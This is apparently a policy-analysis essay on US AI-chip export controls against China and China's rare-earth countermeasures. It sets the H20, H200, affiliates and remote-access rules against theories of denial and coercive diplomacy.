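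China has enough data-centre buildings but too few chips to put in them. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China, against 56 in the United States. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips around the world because it can't meet demand at home.

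Chinese firms have coped with the controls in several ways. The AI developer DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 limits. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing a new model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). Huawei has designed around its shortage of high-bandwidth memory. According to Epoch AI, one version of its Ascend 950 chip uses slower but more plentiful memory and is meant for the first stage of running a finished model, where slow memory matters less. That leaves the high-bandwidth memory for a second version.

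Smuggling was a serious gap in the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and press investigations that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, which allows for undetected cases, was 660,000. That is about a third of China's total AI computing and three-quarters of what Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) puts the share of China's AI computing at almost half once chips that Chinese firms rent abroad are included.

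*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, roughly nine times the power of the Horinger buildings now in operation. Its public evidence comes from trade statistics. By value, China records 75 times as many server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records exports to China. The figures differ because China counts where goods were made and Taiwan counts where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figure.

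Many such servers contain ordinary processors, which are legal to sell. But those that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, and the analysts argue that only AI servers cost that much. They value this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. The inference from prices seems sound, but the 1.5-gigawatt total appears to rest on the firm's own data, which outsiders can't check.

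Denial has worked much better at limiting how many chips China has than at keeping any particular chip out. It has done less to hold back China's AI models. Everlyn and colleagues place China "at the frontier of the global model race". *Hard Then, Harder Now* contrasts China with the Soviet bloc because Chinese firms not only obtain banned technology but also absorb it and innovate with it.

### The backfire argument

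Critics say the controls push China to build what it can no longer buy. Martín Espejo (2026), in *How Denial Funds the Capacity it is Meant to Block*, compares them with Napoleon's blockade of British trade, which led the continent to make the textiles and sugar it had been importing. He charts restrictions on China by the United States and its partners since 2017 against Chinese subsidies for the same industries, and finds both rose in step. He accepts that this doesn't prove causation. The chart is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both lines are running totals, which can only go up, and they count measures rather than money.

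Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, provide a better test. They measured how often developers copied open-source language-model projects to build on them, in the weeks around major American policy events. Copying rose by 0.143 copies per project per week for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also turned more towards methods that need less computing power. The American comparison group helps, but other things could have affected Chinese developers in the same weeks, and the paper claims only an association.

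The main reply is that China was already trying to become self-sufficient in semiconductors before the controls. CSIS points to a 2006 plan to do so and a 2015 roadmap with numerical targets for Chinese-made tools. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though the growth rate fell somewhat after 2021. China also came to dominate solar manufacturing without US controls on the equipment. CSIS accepts that the bans since 2018 made Chinese leaders and companies more eager to replace American technology. But motivation isn't enough, and the 2022 rules also took away the American parts and engineers that had been helping them.

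This is a good answer to the claim that the October 2022 rules created China's chip drive, but a weaker one to the claim that American pressure in general sped it up. In 2019, before any significant US controls applied to the memory maker YMTC, the company and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time on removing American technology because they feared future controls. So the ZTE ban may well have backfired, even if the later rules added little. The slower growth in research spending is also ambiguous, since CSIS itself suggests that stockpiled foreign tools may have temporarily reduced demand for Chinese ones.

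Backfire is a bigger problem for coercion than for denial, because a threat to withhold chips loses its force once China can make its own. Kilcrease described the October 2022 rules as a bet that impairing China's capabilities now was worth more than keeping leverage for later. She thought the bet was safe in the short term but much riskier in the long term, as American chokepoints became vulnerable. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, so the bet seems to be working for now.

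## When chip controls became part of a bargain

The Trump administration has been much more willing than Biden's to bargain over the chip controls. A government can use any control for coercion, even one designed for denial, if it is willing to lift the control and tells the other side what it wants in return. In 2025 and 2026 Washington did this with some chip controls but not others.

### The H20

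Nvidia designed the H20 so that it could sell the chip to China without a licence. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H20 has a TPP of about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which BIS would have required notice for a chip of its density. But its fast memory makes it good at running trained AI models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Washington announced no demand or deadline, so the restriction looked like another attempt to close a gap in a policy of denial.

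Three months later Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences. In a television interview, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary and a lead negotiator with China, then described the restriction as a negotiating chip that the United States had used in talks in Geneva in May and London in June. Washington wanted rare earths from those talks, a group of 17 metals used in the strongest magnets. China had begun requiring export licences for seven of them in April 2025, and the resulting shortages threatened factories in the United States and Europe, as Ganglani (2026) recounts in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*.

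If Bessent was right, the purpose of the H20 restriction changed from denial to coercion in about a month. But officials had said during the talks that the H20 was not up for negotiation, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been lobbying Trump to lift the restriction. Bessent may have been presenting a commercial decision as a diplomatic one.

A short-lived control on chip-design software is a clearer case. In late May 2025, the Commerce Department told the main suppliers of this software that they needed licences to sell to China. American officials were complaining at the time that China was issuing rare-earth licences too slowly, and Beijing knew what Washington wanted. The department withdrew the requirement in early July, after China had agreed in London to issue rare-earth licences faster.

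The H20 was a weak inducement. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip and discouraged local companies from buying it. According to an opinion article in UnHerd, China was pressing for relief from the controls on high-bandwidth memory, which would have helped Huawei far more. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their Chinese revenue in return for licences, but the deal required nothing of Beijing.

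### The affiliates rule and the rare-earth controls

On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions on listed companies to any firm at least half owned by them. Until then, a listed Chinese company could often keep buying American goods through an unlisted subsidiary. Like the earlier repairs, the rule closed a gap and came with no demand on the Chinese government.

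China responded ten days later with its broadest rare-earth controls yet. It added five more metals to its list and, for the first time, claimed authority over products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips under its foreign direct product rules. The controls on foreign-made products would start on 1 December. On 10 October Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November.

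| | China's rare-earth controls | Trump's tariff threat |
|---|---|---|
| What the other side had begun | The affiliates rule | The rare-earth controls |
| Demand | Reverse the recent US restrictions | Drop the new controls |
| Deadline | 1 December, when the widest controls would start | 1 November |
| Threat | Loss of rare-earth supplies | An extra 100% tariff |
| Result | The US suspended the rule for a year | China suspended the controls for a year |

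Trump and Xi settled the matter on 30 October in Busan, South Korea. In the same truce, Trump lowered tariffs, and China promised to buy soybeans again and to crack down on the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

China's use of rare earths fits George's definition of coercive diplomacy better than any of the four American chip rules. Beijing wanted Washington to undo something it had already begun. On 12 October China's commerce ministry complained about the affiliates rule and urged the United States to correct its recent restrictions, and the start date of the Chinese controls left several weeks for talks. The ultimatum was tacit, because the ministry never promised to drop the controls if BIS dropped the rule. Its official justification was national security, the same one BIS gives for its own controls. China can hardly have drafted such an elaborate system in the ten days after the affiliates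 rule, so it probably wanted something like it anyway.

Under George's definition, Beijing would also have to be defending an existing situation. China could say it was restoring the situation that existed on 28 September. Washington could reply that China had restricted rare earths in April, and Beijing could answer that the April controls were a response to Trump's tariffs. Levy's objection to the defensive requirement looks right here, because the classification would depend on which date one starts from.

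In the War on the Rocks article *The Burn and the Choke*, Camba (2026) credits the Chinese threat with securing the American pause. Coercive diplomacy often ends in an exchange, so the fact that both sides suspended something doesn't rule it out. In the Cuban missile crisis, one of George's two clear successes, Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

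What each side gave up matters more. Kennedy gave up missiles that had been in Turkey before the crisis, whereas in Busan Beijing suspended controls it had announced three weeks earlier. In return, the US suspended the affiliates rule for a year. Compared with the day before BIS issued the rule, China had lost little on export controls. Its April licensing system also stayed in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), so it kept much of its leverage. This looks like a partial coercive success for China, although Trump could claim one too, since the new controls he had objected to were on hold.

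### The H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much better chip than the H20, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Its TPP of about 15,800 is nearly seven times the H20's and more than three times the limit of 4,800. The decisions on the H20 and on affiliates had mostly undone measures from the same year, but this one relaxed a central part of the 2022 and 2023 rules. In January 2026 BIS then replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review.

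Trump did not name anything China had to do in return, so the decision was not coercive diplomacy and was hardly a bargain between governments. Camba sees it as a way to keep leverage, reasoning that Chinese companies that buy chips a generation or more behind the best will stay dependent on American hardware and software.

Beijing seems to have seen the same danger. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials were stopping H200s at the border. Two weeks later, it reported that the government had approved a first batch for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips enough to smuggle them, but their government also wants a market for Huawei, so an offer of chips gives Washington less influence over Beijing than the companies' demand would suggest.

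### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Busan truce was due to expire in November 2026. When Xi visited Washington that September, the two governments extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that Bessent said China was meeting its soybean commitment but lagging on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods. American officials also complained that rare-earth deliveries were falling short. On 9 November China extended the suspension of its October 2025 controls to the new date. BIS extended its suspension of the affiliates rule to the same date in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

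A week later, on 16 November, BIS filed a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres abroad to use chips they could not import. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. BIS counts linked sites together, so an operator can't get under the threshold by splitting a customer's work among them.

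Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge licence applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

BIS also began requiring licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. BIS warned that it would consider import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

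The rule does coerce some parties, but not Beijing. The operator of a Malaysian data centre knows what to do, by when, and what will happen otherwise. It can get a licence or rent less to Chinese customers. The Malaysian government faces a vaguer demand, to stop tolerating evasion, with no deadline. China's government has no step to take. Toward China the rule is a form of denial, since BIS wrote that the restrictions would "undermine the ability" of Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips.

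BIS filed the rule two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen to meet Xi, and it took effect on the day they met, which might suggest that Washington wanted something to trade. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also lists the Treasury and the National Security Council as co-authors. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) So Bessent's department helped write a new control while he was negotiating with China. But Washington made no public demand of Beijing when it issued the rule. It could still relax the rule in exchange for something, as Bessent said it had done with the H20, and case-by-case licensing would make that easy.

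China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). In everyday use, the phrase covers almost any use of economic power to hurt or constrain another country, including denial. In George's sense, the charge is wrong about China but has some merit for the five added countries. The ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, did complain of American interference in trade between China and other countries.

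The commerce ministry's reply was closer to coercive diplomacy. It asked Washington to return to consultation and threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry set no deadline and didn't specify the countermeasures, so its reply was a weak form of George's try-and-see approach.

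Beijing could then have retaliated simply by letting its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States resume. It had suspended the ban in November 2025, and the suspension was due to lapse on 27 November 2026. On 24 November, it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". The new deadline falls a little over two weeks after the truce expires, so Beijing can still use the ban as a threat then.

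The Shenzhen summit was friendly but produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology (EconoTimes, *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved*, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two leaders hugging at the airport. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told Ganglani that the main issue was what conditions the two sides would have to meet to extend the truce beyond January. Neither government has made clear what those conditions are, which George would call the terms of settlement.

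### Why both sides doubt promises of relief

Even clear terms may fail if the target doubts that the coercer will keep to them. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Reid Pauly's book *The Art of Coercion*, describes an "assurance dilemma" in which the steps that make a coercer's threat more believable often make its promise of relief harder to believe.

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) tested part of this with a survey experiment. A nationally representative sample of Americans read about a hypothetical dispute in which China made demands on the United States. The descriptions varied in how powerful China was and whether it had shown restraint in the past. Respondents found China's threats more believable when it was more powerful, but its promises less believable. They found its promises more believable when it had a record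 of restraint. Survey respondents aren't heads of government, so the experiment is better evidence for the logic than for what Xi or Trump will do.

Pauly applies the idea to the 1941 oil embargo, whose failure George and Simons attributed mainly to the size of the American demand. Japan offered significant concessions in late August. Roosevelt replied on 3 September by adding two conditions, and in late November, when Japan was again ready to make concessions, he added ten more demands. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would stay whatever they did.

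Chinese officials have reasons to think the same about chips. One problem Pauly identifies is that a coercer may attach several demands to the same punishment, so that conceding one brings no relief. The truce ties chip-related rules to soybeans, fentanyl, rare earths and tariffs, so China could deliver on one and still lose the truce over another.

Another problem is what Pauly calls spoilers, people on the coercer's own side who want more and can impose punishments themselves. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that officials in Beijing blame the latest controls on divisions inside the administration. If they are right, a promise from Trump may not bind the people who write the rules. Congress could also impose its own controls.

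Pauly warns that a target cannot really avoid a threat if the coercer is pursuing brute force "under the guise of coercion". When one administration offers to relax, in return for something, controls that the last one meant as denial, Beijing has to wonder whether Washington has dropped the old aim or will find a new reason to restrict the same chips.

Washington has its own doubts, because China kept its April 2025 licensing system throughout the truce and can slow rare-earth shipments without formally breaking any promise. That makes American complaints about late deliveries hard to settle. Both governments have responded with short, matching suspensions. These limit what either can lose if the other cheats, but they also prevent companies from planning beyond January.

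### Whether to trade controls away

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, takes the pure denial position. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he welcomed the remote-access rule and said that the most advanced American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Denial works only if the controls last. If Chinese companies expect Washington to lift a control in the next round of talks, they can wait, and suppliers and allies have less reason to bear the cost of enforcing it.

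Camba provides the best argument for keeping the chip controls. He thinks China's leverage over rare earths will fade because every disruption pushes other countries to build mines and refineries. If those projects open on schedule, they could weaken that leverage considerably by the early 2030s. Each new generation of chips, meanwhile, renews American leverage. On this view, Washington would be foolish to give up the controls for relief from rare earth pressure that will fade anyway.

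He probably overstates both halves. He calls rare earths a "single-use weapon", but China used them in April 2025 and again that October, and the threat still shaped the talks in November 2026. He expects other countries to be slowest to replace heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium, and China still requires licences for both. On chips, he relied on an estimate that smuggling supplied 6 to 10% of China's AI computing, but Epoch AI has since put the share at about a third.

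The case for trading rests on the view that the controls are already being evaded and will lose their effect anyway. The UnHerd article argues that China will eventually make its own advanced chips, and that selling it somewhat weaker American ones would delay this and bring in money for research. It supports keeping strict limits on the most advanced chipmaking equipment. Beijing's restrictions on buying the H20 and H200 count against this argument, because they show that it has already decided not to let Chinese companies become too dependent on American chips.

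Much depends on what Washington trades. If it suspends the affiliates rule for a year and then restores it, the only loss is what listed companies bought through their subsidiaries in the meantime. But it can't take back H200s that are already running in Chinese data centres. Lifting controls on high-bandwidth memory would be the concession that most appeals to Beijing and most weakens denial, since memory is what limits Huawei's output.
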